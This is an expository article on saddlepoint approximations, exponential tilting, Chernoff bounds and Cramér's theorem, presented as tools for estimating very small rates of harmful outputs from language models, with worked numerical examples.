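# Saddlepoint approximation and exponentially tilted importance sampling for rare harmful AI outputs

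## Why can a very small failure rate not be measured by counting failures?

The saddlepoint approximation and exponentially tilted importance sampling are two methods for estimating the probability of events too rare to observe in any practical number of trials. The saddlepoint approximation is a formula for the probability that a random quantity exceeds a high threshold. It relies mainly on the cumulant generating function, which summarises the quantity's distribution. Tilted importance sampling is a simulation method that draws from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, then weights each draw to correct for the alteration. Both methods have long been used in insurance mathematics and engineering to estimate the probabilities of ruinous claims and component failures. AI developers now face a similar problem. Before releasing a chatbot that has been through safety training,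 a developer would like to know whether it gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations or once in a billion.

### What a failure rate is

The failure rate p is the probability that an AI system produces a given harmful output. This probability means little until we specify which inputs the system receives and how often, how much randomness goes into its answers, and which answers count as harmful.

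The inputs matter most, because a system that almost never fails on ordinary questions may fail often on questions designed to break it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that inputs far too rare to show up in training can become much more likely in use, especially when an adversary chooses them. A failure rate measured on one distribution of inputs therefore does not apply to another.

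A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. It then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, so the same input can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the same input always produces the same answer.

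A judge, which may be a classifier, another model or a person, decides whether an output is harmful. One experiment in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used a crude judge that checked whether an answer about a dangerous substance contained a telltale keyword. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* imagines a more ambitious judge, a "catastrophe detector" that flags any proposed action leading to large-scale harm. The judge's mistakes directly affect p.

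In symbols, let x be an input drawn from a distribution D, let y be the model's answer to it, and let C(y) equal 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 if not. Then

p = P(C(y) = 1),

where the probability runs over the draw of the input and the draw of the answer together.

Research so far has mostly studied one of these two sources of chance while removing the other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, fix a single prompt, such as a request for a story, and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled responses are toxic. Wu and Hilton instead set the temperature to 0 and randomize the input, drawing each token independently from sources such as hexadecimal characters or English words in no grammatical order. They count it as a failure when the model picks one particular token as its next word. They acknowledge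 that this harmless stand-in for real harm is unrealistic, since a developer worried about a single token could filter it out. But the event is exactly defined, and its rate can be checked with enough computation.

Whether a deployed chatbot fails depends on both which query it receives and which answer is sampled. Jones and colleagues give every query x an "elicitation probability", the chance that a sampled answer to that query shows the behaviour. The overall failure rate is the average of these probabilities over all queries. A rate of one in a million could mean that every query produces a failure once in a million answers, or that one query in a million produces a failure every time. Someone who draws queries at random, samples one answer to each and counts the failures will see the same statistics in both cases, although the remedies would be quite different.

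### The cost of direct sampling

Direct sampling means drawing from the unmodified system n times, counting the failures and dividing by n. Let I₁, …, Iₙ be the judge's verdicts, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that the estimate is their average. Each verdict has mean p. Since the square of a 0-or-1 variable is the variable itself, each has variance p − p² = p(1 − p). The variances of independent draws add up, which gives the average a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of that, and dividing it by p gives the relative error:

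relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)).

When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1, so the expression for the relative error simplifies to approximately 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. The precision of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how many failures are observed. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. At p = 10⁻⁶, collecting them takes about 100 million draws, and a relative error of 1% would take 10 billion.

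Liu and colleagues give a more lenient figure of about a million samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁵. That many samples would contain ten failures on average and give a relative error of about 32%, which is enough to estimate little more than the order of magnitude. At 500 tokens per answer, 100 million answers contain 50 billion tokens, all of which the judge must also process. In the fixed-prompt setting, this measures the failure rate of only one prompt.

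The ordinary standard error, which is not divided by p, hides the difficulty. With p = 10⁻⁶ and a thousand draws, it is about 0.00003, which looks small but is some thirty times p. Increasing the sample to 100,000 draws still doesn't give a usable estimate. With probability 90%, the sample contains no failures and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least 10⁻⁵, or ten times p. The method is unbiased, so the estimates average out to p over many repetitions, even though none of them is close to p.

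To establish the true rates in their experiment, Wu and Hilton ran each of their models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for every input distribution. This was feasible because the models were tiny, with four layers at most. They then picked target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A token at the bottom of that range is expected to occur only about four times in 4.3 billion draws, so its "true" rate has a relative error of nearly 50%. The estimation methods under test had a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls, about 65,000. With that budget, direct sampling would find a token of probability 10⁻⁶ in roughly one run out of sixteen.

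### What a clean test shows

Most safety tests of a well-behaved system find no failures. The formula for relative error requires the true failure rate p, and substituting the estimate of zero gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the test proved the system never fails. A better approach is to find the largest p for which seeing no failures would not be surprising.

If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failure in n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. For small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 2.996, and hence

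p ≈ 3/n.

If n draws produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, a run with no failures would have had less than a 5% chance. The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that p lies below 3/n, which would require a prior distribution for p. The limit also assumes that the draws are independent, that they come from the distribution the system will encounter in use, and that the judge missed no failures. A thousand rewordings of twenty questions, for example, would violate the independence assumption.

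According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries. Seeing no failures in 1,000 queries supports the claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. Supporting a limit of one in a million takes three million queries with no failures. Wu and Hilton note that the sample mean is almost always zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, so counting cannot distinguish even rates that far apart.

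Even a very small failure rate can matter because current deployments are so large. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At one harmful answer per million messages, that is more than 2,500 harmful answers a day. The number of messages has probably grown since then, because OpenAI put its users at over half a billion at the time, and its *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than 1 billion people using ChatGPT. This calculation assumes that p is the failure rate over all messages. If testers measured p only on hostile prompts, it applies only to the share of traffic that resembles those prompts.

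For the expected number of failures to stay below one a day at ChatGPT's 2025 traffic, p must be below 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. By the rule of three, a developer could support that limit only by judging 7.5 billion draws, equal to three full days of that traffic, and finding every one harmless. The Alignment Research Center observes that even billions of samples might not contain a single instance of behaviour that must never happen.

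### From counting failures to measuring a tail

Direct sampling is wasteful in another way. An answer that came within a hair of being harmful and an answer about the weather both enter the count as zero. A graded score keeps the difference between them. Let S be a number that rises as an output comes closer to the harm in question, and let a failure be any output whose score reaches a threshold a. Then

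p = P(S ≥ a).

Liu and colleagues define their rare events in this way, with a score that usually comes from a trained evaluator, such as a reward model (a network trained to predict which answers people prefer). In Wu and Hilton's setting, a natural score is the target token's logit minus the largest logit in the vocabulary. This score reaches the threshold of 0 when the target token has the largest logit and is negative otherwise. It is unclear whether a good score exists for a given harm, particularly if the judge only answers yes or no.

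If we score many answers and plot how often each score occurs, most scores fall near the middle and the plot thins out towards either end. The thin stretch at the far end is the tail of the distribution, and the failure rate p is the share of the total area that lies beyond a. To estimate p, we need to estimate the size of this tail area, and harmless answers provide evidence about it. Ten thousand harmless answers give ten thousand scores, which trace the shape of the curve as it approaches a.

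Tracing the curve as far as the data go still leaves the part beyond them. The obvious move is to compute the mean and standard deviation of the scores, draw the normal curve (the familiar bell shape) that has the same two values, and read off its area beyond a. A small example shows how badly this can go. Let S be the sum of m = 10 independent exponential variables with mean 1. An exponential variable is a standard model of a waiting time: it is never negative, usually small and now and then large, and it exceeds x with probability e⁻ˣ. The sum has mean 10 and variance 10, hence a standard deviation of about 3.16. Its tail has an exact formula,

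P(S ≥ a) = e⁻ᵃ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a⁹/9!),

so one can check the normal curve against the truth at any threshold.

| Threshold a | Exact probability | Normal curve | Exact ÷ normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.070 | 0.057 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.0050 | 0.00078 | 6.4 |
| 25 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 210 |
| 30 | 7.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 56,000 |

At a = 15 the normal curve is usable. At a = 30, where direct sampling would need about 14 million draws for a relative error of 10%, it is too low by a factor of 56,000. This factor grows without limit as a increases, because the normal curve falls off with the exponential of the squared distance from the mean, while the tail of this sum falls off more like e⁻ᵃ. The fit could not have revealed the error, because the mean and standard deviation depend almost entirely on the common scores near the middle, and many distributions share those two values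 but differ wildly further out. The central limit theorem, which says that sums of many independent terms look approximately normal, is of little help here because it covers the region within a few standard deviations of the mean, and a = 30 is more than six away.

The normal curve can also overestimate a tail probability. Ten tosses of a fair coin can't produce more than ten heads, but the normal curve with the same mean and variance gives 11 or more heads a probability of about 7 in 100,000.

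The same weakness appears in work on language models. Wu and Hilton fitted a normal curve to the logit difference, with some extra parameters tuned to improve the fit, and found it barely better than guessing one constant for every token. Jones and colleagues took between 100 and 1,000 queries about dangerous substances, fitted a normal curve to a transformed version of each query's elicitation probability, and used it to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of further queries. The forecast was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for a fit to only the ten highest scores. When they instead forecast the fraction of queries that would exceed a set elicitation probability, the normal curve was typically wrong by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000, and the fit to the top ten by a factor of six or seven. Underestimates are the dangerous errors here, because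 they can lead a developer to believe that an unsafe system is safe. Fitting the tail directly works better, but it relies on ten data points, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast depends on which queries happen to be in the evaluation set.

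## What do the cumulant generating function and exponential tilting do?

To capture the far tail, which the mean and the variance miss, a summary of the distribution has to give extra weight to high scores. The cumulant generating function does this with an exponential:

K(θ) = log E[exp(θS)],

where E is the average over the system's ordinary draws, log is the natural logarithm and θ is a number that the analyst chooses. At θ = 0 every draw counts equally, and K(0) = 0. At θ = 0.5, a draw with a score of 30 counts e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much as a draw with a score of 10. The larger θ is, the more K(θ) depends on the highest scores.

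The name comes from the series

K(θ) = κ₁θ + κ₂θ²/2 + κ₃θ³/6 + …,

whose coefficients, the cumulants, are the derivatives of K at zero. The first two are the mean and the variance, and the third measures how lopsided the distribution is. For a normal distribution every cumulant after the second is zero, so fitting a normal curve amounts to cutting this series off after two terms.

### Tilting a distribution

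Exponential tilting applies the same weights to the distribution itself. If P(y) is the probability of an output y (together with the input that led to it), the tilted probability is

P_θ(y) = P(y) exp(θS(y)) / E[exp(θS)] = P(y) exp(θS(y) − K(θ)).

The division makes the new probabilities add up to one. Suppose that 90% of outputs score 0, 9% score 1 and 1% score 2, and choose θ so that e^θ = 10. The weights are then 1, 10 and 100, and multiplying them by the original probabilities gives 0.9, 0.9 and 1. Dividing by their total of 2.8 gives new probabilities of 32%, 32% and 36%, so the share of outputs that score 2 rises from 1% to 36%.

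The idea came from insurance. F. Esscher used a similar transformation in 1932 to study insurers' risk, as Harald Cramér noted in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (2018), the English translation of his 1938 French paper.

The derivatives of K describe the tilted distribution. Differentiating once gives

K'(θ) = E[S exp(θS)] / E[exp(θS)] = E_θ[S],

where E_θ is the average over tilted draws. The slope of K at θ is therefore the mean score after tilting by θ. In the small example the mean rises from 0.11 to 1.04. Differentiating again gives

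K''(θ) = E_θ[S²] − (E_θ[S])²,

which is the variance of the score after tilting. A variance is never negative, so the slope of K never decreases as θ grows, which is what it means for K to be convex. Unless the score is constant, the tilted mean rises strictly with θ, and at most one value of θ can bring it to the threshold a. That value, the solution of K'(θ) = a, is the saddlepoint.

Also, if S = X₁ + … + X_m and the terms are independent, K for S is the sum of the K's of the terms. This is because exp(θS) is a product of independent factors, so its average is the product of their averages, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. Tilting by S tilts each term separately and leaves the terms independent.

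With these facts, the sum of ten exponential variables takes only a few lines. For a single term with mean 1, the average of exp(θX) is the integral of e^(θx)e^(−x) over positive x, which is 1/(1 − θ) if θ is below 1 and infinite otherwise. Ten terms give

K(θ) = −10 log(1 − θ), for θ < 1.

The tilted mean is K'(θ) = 10/(1 − θ). Setting it equal to the threshold of 30 gives a saddlepoint of θ = 2/3. *Some applications and methods of large deviations in finance and insurance* (Pham, 2008) shows in general that an exponential variable remains exponential after tilting. Here, tilting raises each term's mean from 1 to 3, so the tilted sum has mean 30 and variance 90. The tilted sum reaches the threshold in about 46% of draws, compared with about seven in a million for the original sum.

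The tail probability depends heavily on whether the terms are independent. If S is instead a single exponential variable counted ten times, so that S = 10X, its mean is still 10, but it reaches 30 whenever X reaches 3. The probability of that is about 5%, which is about 7,000 times the probability for ten independent terms. An AI system's score is seldom a sum of independent terms, because each token of an answer depends on the tokens before it. K is still well defined for such a score, but it can't be found by adding the K's of the parts.

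### Why tilted failures are typical failures

A method that makes failures common is of limited use if the real system would hardly ever produce those failures. Searching for the highest-scoring prompt can have this problem. Exponential tilting avoids it because the weight exp(θS(y) − K(θ)) depends on the output only through its score.

The proof is short. Take all the outputs whose score is exactly s. Under tilting, the share of one such output y within this group is

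P(y) exp(θs − K(θ)) / Σ P(y′) exp(θs − K(θ)),

where the sum runs over every output y′ with score s. The exponential factor is the same in every term, so it cancels, leaving P(y)/Σ P(y′). This is the share that y had within the group before tilting. (For continuous outputs, densities and integrals replace the probabilities and sums.) If four fifths of the system's answers at some score are dangerous recipes and one fifth are threats, then four fifths of the tilted answers at that score are recipes too. A developer who wants to know what the system's failures look like can therefore learn it from tilted draws.

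The guarantee holds for each score separately, but not for all failures taken together, because tilting changes how often each score occurs, including scores above the threshold. In the toy example, the sums that reach 30 average 31.4 in the original distribution and 38.2 in the tilted one. Rare failures usually land just past the threshold, whereas tilted draws often land well past it. Describing the typical failure from tilted draws therefore requires giving higher scores less weight.

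### The Chernoff bound

K also gives an upper limit on the failure rate. For any θ ≥ 0, the quantity exp(θ(S − a)) is at least 1 whenever S reaches a, and it is positive the rest of the time. It is therefore never smaller than the judge's verdict of 1 or 0. Averaging both over the system's draws gives

p = P(S ≥ a) ≤ E[exp(θ(S − a))] = exp(K(θ) − θa).

This is the Chernoff bound. According to the Stanford Statistics Department's *Remembering Herman Chernoff (1923–2026)* (2026), Chernoff introduced it in 1952 for testing hypotheses, and computer scientists now use it to guarantee that an algorithm's error rate stays low.

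Every θ ≥ 0 yields a valid bound, so one may as well pick the θ that yields the lowest. The derivative of K(θ) − θa is K'(θ) − a, which is zero at the saddlepoint, and because K is convex this point is a minimum. The rate function collects the result:

K*(a) = the largest value of θa − K(θ) over θ.

For any threshold above the mean, p ≤ exp(−K*(a)). For the sum of ten exponential variables and a = 30, the choice of θ makes a large difference:

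| θ | Mean of the tilted sum | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2/3 | 30 | 1.22 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.8 | 50 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9 | 100 | 0.019 |

At the saddlepoint, K*(30) = 20 − 10 log 3 ≈ 9.01, which gives a bound of 1.22 × 10⁻⁴. This is 17 times the exact probability of 7.12 × 10⁻⁶, but a bound computed from the true K can't be too low, whereas the normal curve's 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰ was too low by a factor of 56,000. The bound is also far tighter than Chebyshev's inequality, the standard bound when only the mean and variance are known, which gives 0.025 here.

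The rate function K*(a) is also the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the original at the saddlepoint. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another. It is the average, over draws from the first, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first's probability to the second's. For the tilted and original distributions, that logarithm is θS − K(θ). The mean score of tilted draws at the saddlepoint is a, so the average is θa − K(θ), which equals K*(a). For any other distribution of outputs with mean score a, the divergence from the original equals K*(a) plus the divergence from the tilted distribution. Since a divergence is never negative, tilting is the smallest change, by this measure, that raises the mean score to the threshold.

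### Cramér's theorem

An upper bound could in principle be far above the truth. Cramér proved that for sums of many independent terms with the same distribution, no bound can have a better exponent. Let K₁ be the cumulant generating function of a single term, and let the threshold grow with the number of terms, so that a = mx for some fixed x above the mean of one term. Then

(1/m) log P(S ≥ mx) → −K₁*(x) as m → ∞.

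For exponential terms with mean 1, K₁*(x) = x − 1 − log x. At x = 3 this is 0.901, and multiplying by 10 for the ten terms gives the 9.01 found above.

The Chernoff bound shows that the probability cannot shrink more slowly than this. To show that it cannot shrink faster, Pham tilts each term to the saddlepoint and considers only sums between mx and m(x + ε), for a small ε. Converting tilted probabilities back into original ones means multiplying by exp(mK₁(θ) − θS), which is at least exp(−mK₁*(x) − mθε) for sums in this range. Tilting puts the mean of the sum exactly at the threshold mx, where the central limit theorem works well, so about half of the tilted draws fall in this range when m is large. The original probability is therefore at least roughly half of exp(−mK₁*(x) − mθε). Taking the logarithm, dividing by m, and letting m grow and then ε shrink gives the limit.

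The same comparison explains why the normal curve did so badly. Cramér pointed out that when the threshold grows in proportion to m, the logarithm of the normal approximation to the tail probability generally differs from the true logarithm by a constant factor. The normal curve uses only the first two terms of the series for K, which in the toy example are 10θ + 5θ². This puts the saddlepoint at θ = 2, where the true K is infinite, and gives an exponent of 20 instead of 9.01. That difference accounts for a factor of 59,000, which is practically the whole error.

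Cramér's theorem determines only the exponential order of the probability. Dividing the logarithm by m removes the effect of any factor that grows or shrinks more slowly than an exponential, so the limit would be the same if every probability were a thousand times larger. The Chernoff bound can therefore become a worse estimate of the probability as m grows. In the toy sum with x = 3, the bound is 17 times the exact probability with 10 terms, 51 times with 100 and about 159 times with 1,000. Over the same range, −(1/m) log P falls from 1.19 to 0.94 to 0.91, approaching the theorem's limit of 0.901.

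At m = 10, the bound is one failure in 8,000 conversations, but the true rate is one in 140,000. A developer who needs to distinguish these rates also needs the factor missing from the bound. Cramér derived this factor for sums whose terms have a smooth component and found that it shrinks like 1/√m. *Probabilities of very large deviations* credits Bahadur and Ranga Rao with extending the result to variables of all types in 1960. The saddlepoint approximation computes this factor from K.

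The theorem is also of limited use for AI systems because it describes a sum as the number of independent terms, m, grows, and the score of an answer usually has no such m that could grow. The Chernoff bound applies even when the score is not a sum, as long as the cumulant generating function K is finite.

### When K is infinite

K(θ) is finite for some positive θ only if the upper tail of the score falls off at least as fast as some exponential. The exponential variable is a borderline case, because its tail e⁻ˣ shrinks faster than e^(θx) grows only when θ is below 1. Cramér assumed that K is finite in a range around zero, and textbooks call this assumption Cramér's condition.

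Power-law tails violate this condition. If P(S > s) falls like 1/s³, for example, exp(θs) eventually outgrows s³ for every positive θ, so the average of exp(θS) is infinite. The log-normal distribution, which describes a variable whose logarithm is normal, also violates it. Its density falls roughly like exp(−(log s)²/2), and θs eventually exceeds (log s)²/2 for every positive θ. The log-normal case is easy to miss because all its moments are finite.

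For such scores there is no upward tilt, and the Chernoff bound reduces to its value at θ = 0, which is p ≤ 1. Cerf and Petit (2010), in *A short proof of Cramér's theorem in R*, prove a version of the theorem that allows K to be infinite, but here the limit is zero, which shows only that the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential in m. Other methods cover some of these cases. *A subexponential version of Cramér's theorem* (2022) derives a rate function that does not come from K, and *The large and moderate deviations approach in geometric functional analysis* (2024) gives a version for tails that fall like exp(−s^r) with r below 1. Heavy-tailed sums need different methods because they typically become large through one enormous term. By contrast, a sum of ten exponential variables typically reaches 30 because many terms are somewhat larger than usual, which tilting imitates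 by raising every term's mean to 3.

If a score S cannot exceed b, then K(θ) is finite for every positive θ, because exp(θS) cannot exceed exp(θb) and so K(θ) ≤ θb. For example, a classifier's probability that an answer is harmful lies between 0 and 1, so its K is always finite. Capping an unbounded score at a or any higher level also makes K finite, and it does not change p because the same outputs reach the threshold. For a log-normal score, we can instead take the logarithm, since S ≥ a exactly when log S ≥ log a, and log S is normal. The drawback is that if S is a sum, its logarithm no longer is.

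A bounded score may have no finite saddlepoint if the threshold equals its maximum. This happens with the logit difference suggested earlier for Wu and Hilton's experiments, which can reach its threshold of 0 but never exceed it. As long as some inputs score below 0, the tilted mean stays below 0 for every finite θ, so K'(θ) = 0 has no solution. The Chernoff bound falls toward p as θ grows, but computing that limit is the same problem as estimating p. Subtracting the largest logit among the other tokens, rather than the largest of all, gives a score that can exceed 0 and therefore a finite saddlepoint.

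A finite K may also depend almost entirely on outputs that nobody has seen. Suppose a score is 100 once in a billion draws and 0 otherwise. At θ = 0.3, the average of exp(θS) is about 10,700, and the zero scores contribute only about 1 of that. A million ordinary draws would almost certainly all score 0, giving an estimate of 0 for K(0.3) when the true value is about 9.3. Knowing that K exists therefore doesn't solve the problem of estimating it from data.

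## How does the saddlepoint approximation compute a tail probability?

The saddlepoint approximation uses the curvature of K at the saddlepoint to supply the factor missing from the Chernoff bound. H. E. Daniels introduced the method to statistics in 1954 with a formula for the density f(s), the height of the probability curve at a score s. The tail formula commonly used today comes from Lugannani and Rice's *Saddle Point Approximation for the Distribution of the Sum* (1980).

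### The density formula as an integral

Daniels started from the fact that K determines the whole distribution. At an imaginary number it, where i is the square root of −1, exp(K(it)) is the average of exp(itS), and Fourier inversion recovers the density from these averages. The integral runs along the imaginary axis, but for smooth densities the path can be moved sideways to pass through any real θ at which K is finite, without changing the result:

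f(s) = (1/2π) ∫ exp(K(θ + it) − (θ + it)s) dt,

with t running from −∞ to ∞.

The choice of θ does not change the exact value, but it greatly affects how hard that value is to approximate. In the toy sum at s = 30 with θ = 0, the integrand has size 1 at t = 0 and oscillates, and its positive and negative parts cancel, leaving only 0.00003. A small error anywhere along the path would be much larger than that remainder. With θ at the saddlepoint, the integrand never exceeds 0.00012, and most of the total comes from a single hump around t = 0.

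The name "saddlepoint" describes the surface that this path crosses. Along the real axis, K(θ) − θs is lowest at the point where K'(θ) = s. Along a line at right angles to the axis, the same point is the highest, as on a saddle or a mountain pass. Near it,

K(θ + it) − (θ + it)s ≈ K(θ) − θs − ½K''(θ)t².

The term in t has dropped out because K'(θ) = s. What remains is a bell curve in t, whose integral is √(2π/K''(θ)), and so

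f(s) ≈ exp(K(θ) − θs) / √(2πK''(θ)).

### The density formula as a tilted normal curve

Moving the path to θ is equivalent to tilting the distribution by θ, as Alghamdi, Asoodeh and colleagues (2022), in *The Saddle-Point Accountant for Differential Privacy*, show. The same formula therefore has a derivation without complex numbers. Rearranging the definition of tilting gives

f(s) = exp(K(θ) − θs) f_θ(s),

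where f_θ is the density of the tilted score. This holds exactly for every θ. Now choose the θ that puts the tilted mean at s, and replace f_θ(s) by the height of a normal curve at its own mean, 1/√(2πK''(θ)). The result is Daniels's formula.

The error is relative because the tiny factor exp(K(θ) − θs) is exact and only f_θ(s), a number of ordinary size, is approximated. In the toy example at s = 30, the tilted density is 0.0417 and the normal curve gives 0.0421, which is 0.8% too high. Multiplying both by the exact factor, 1.22 × 10⁻⁴, gives 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ and 5.12 × 10⁻⁶, still 0.8% apart. A normal curve fitted to the original distribution can also have a small absolute error at s = 30, but an error of 0.0004 would be about eighty times the density there.

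A normal approximation also works best at the centre. For a sum of m terms, its largest error comes from skewness and shrinks like 1/√m. This error is zero at the mean, which leaves an error that shrinks like 1/m. The textbook chapter *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean* compares the method to using a short Taylor series at many points instead of one long series at one point.

For a single exponential variable, the formula is about 8% too high at every score, as Martin (2012), in *Saddlepoint methods in portfolio theory*, points out. The error is constant because an exponential variable stays exponential under tilting, so the normal curve is always replacing the same shape. With ten terms the error falls to the 0.8% found above. Multiplying by the next factor in the series,

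1 + K''''(θ)/(8K''(θ)²) − 5K'''(θ)²/(24K''(θ)³),

reduces it to 0.004%.

### From the density to the tail

A failure rate is an area under the density, so the next step is to add up everything beyond a. Keep θ fixed at the saddlepoint for a. Then

P(S ≥ a) = exp(K(θ) − θa) × E_θ[exp(−θ(S − a)), counting only S ≥ a].

The first factor is the Chernoff bound, which omits the second factor. If the tilted score is roughly normal and θ is large compared with 1/√K''(θ), the exponential decays before the normal curve has fallen much. The second factor is then about 1/(u√(2π)), where u = θ√K''(θ). Since K'' grows in proportion to the number of terms, m, this factor shrinks like 1/√m. In the toy example the second factor is 0.063, so the estimated tail probability is 7.68 × 10⁻⁶, about 8% above the exact value.

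This simple version fails near the mean, where θ and u approach zero and the estimate grows without limit. Integrating over the whole upper half of the normal curve avoids that and gives

exp(K(θ) − θa + u²/2) (1 − Φ(u)),

where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below u. Robinson proposed an estimate of this kind in 1982. For the toy sum it gives 7.50 × 10⁻⁶, which is 5% too high.

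Lugannani and Rice obtained a more accurate formula by going back to the integral. The integrand for a tail probability has an extra factor of 1/z, where z = θ + it, and this factor is infinite at zero. They changed variables so that the exponent became exactly quadratic, split off the part containing the infinity and integrated it exactly, which produces a normal tail. The remainder is smooth, and they applied the usual saddlepoint expansion to it. To leading order,

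P(S ≥ a) ≈ 1 − Φ(w) + φ(w)(1/u − 1/w),

where φ is the standard normal density and

w = √(2(θa − K(θ))), u = θ√K''(θ),

with w taking a minus sign if a is below the mean. The quantity under the square root is twice the rate function K*(a), so w is the number of standard deviations at which a normal variable would have the same Chernoff bound. If S is itself normal, w and u both equal the ordinary distance from the mean in standard deviations, the correction vanishes and the formula is exact.

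For the toy sum at a = 30, the saddlepoint is θ = 2/3, with K*(30) = 9.014 and K'' = 90, so w = 4.246 and u = 6.325. The normal tail beyond w is 1.089 × 10⁻⁵, and the correction is −0.376 × 10⁻⁵. Adding the two gives an estimate of 7.13 × 10⁻⁶, against an exact value of 7.12 × 10⁻⁶, an error of 0.07%. The calculation takes a few operations on a pocket calculator, apart from solving K'(θ) = a.

At the mean itself, w and u are both zero and the formula contains one infinity minus another. The difference has a finite limit, which gives

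P(S ≥ mean) ≈ ½ − K'''(0)/(6√(2π) K''(0)^(3/2)).

For the toy sum, this limit is 0.4579, which agrees with the exact value to four decimal places. Software should switch to the limit close to the mean, where subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers loses precision.

### Comparison with an Edgeworth series

An Edgeworth series is the older way to improve on the normal curve. It keeps the curve centred at the ordinary mean and adds corrections built from the third and higher cumulants, each multiplied by a polynomial in the distance from the mean. The comparison below uses the toy sum's third and fourth cumulants and includes the term in the squared third cumulant.

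| Threshold a | Exact | Lugannani–Rice | Edgeworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.06985 | 0.06987 | 0.0690 |
| 20 | 0.004995 | 0.004997 | 0.0055 |
| 25 | 2.215 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.216 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 | 7.122 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.127 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁸ |

At a = 30 the Edgeworth estimate is too low by a factor of about 160. Its polynomials can't correct this because they multiply a normal density that is already far too small. In the other tail, the series with only the third-cumulant correction gives a negative probability, −0.24%, that the sum falls below 0.5. Tilting avoids both problems by moving the centre of the approximation along with the threshold. For averages of five uniform variables, *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean* reports errors of at most about 2.5% for the Lugannani–Rice formula and up to 20% for Edgeworth.

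### Scores that are whole numbers

Some scores can only be whole numbers, such as the number of forbidden instructions in an answer. The tail probability then falls in steps as the threshold a rises, and a formula that assumes a smooth density approximates the midpoint of each step. In effect it estimates P(S > a) + ½P(S = a), which leaves out half the probability that S equals a. Far out in the tail, that half can be a large share of P(S ≥ a).

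The correction follows from the derivation. The 1/θ inside 1/u comes from integrating exp(−θ(s − a)) over all s above a. If the score moves in steps of 1, a sum replaces the integral, and 1 + e^(−θ) + e^(−2θ) + … equals 1/(1 − e^(−θ)). So w stays as it is and u becomes

u = (1 − e^(−θ))√K''(θ).

The probability of at least 70 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 3.93 × 10⁻⁵. The uncorrected formula gives 2.61 × 10⁻⁵, which is a third too low, and the corrected formula matches the true value to three significant figures. The correction requires all possible scores to lie on one evenly spaced grid. Niu, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Saddlepoint approximations for plug-in resampling* that the standard version does not directly apply to sums whose discrete terms carry many different weights.

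### What the accuracy depends on

The approximation assumes that the tilted score is close to normal near its mean, usually because the score is a sum of many independent terms of similar size. The approximation can also be accurate when tilting preserves the shape of the score's distribution. Daniels proved that the density formula is exact, apart from a constant factor, for the normal, gamma (which includes sums of exponential variables) and inverse normal distributions. The toy example has both advantages, so its error of 0.07% is smaller than one should expect in general.

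Proofs of relative accuracy are less common than the method's reputation suggests. *The saddlepoint approximation for averages of conditionally independent random variables* (2024) observes that the literature often states relative error bounds informally, while the rigorous results frequently concern absolute error. Niu and colleagues prove a relative bound for the Lugannani–Rice formula with a finite number of independent terms. The error is at most a constant times

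B(1 + Z)/√m,

where Z is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the mean, and B measures how irregular the terms are. The bound applies only when this quantity is small enough, and the theorem does not specify the constants. In the toy example B is about 1 and the whole quantity is about 2.3, so the theorem offers little reassurance there, even though the formula is nearly exact.

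B also matters for sums of rare events. If each term is 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise, the expected number of ones replaces m in the bound. A million answers that each have a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged therefore count as roughly one term.

A single score that is not a sum has m = 1, and an expansion in powers of 1/m guarantees nothing about it. The formula often works anyway. *Saddlepoint Approximations for the Mean* tried it on several single variables:

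- For a uniform variable, the tail estimate was within about 10%.
- For a sum of exponential variables whose number was itself random, it was within half a percent.
- For a density with several humps, it was off by up to about 30%.
- For a lopsided "extreme value" density, it gave 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ far out in the short tail, where the exact value was 5.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The chapter concluded that even a single variable with a many-humped distribution could not make the approximation break down. But according to *SINR Outage Evaluation in Cellular Networks* (2017), a study of interference in mobile phone networks, the formula can return a probability below 0 or above 1 when the distribution is highly skewed or heavy-tailed. The paper describes a generalisation that replaces the normal curve with another base distribution, which helps if someone knows a suitable one in advance.

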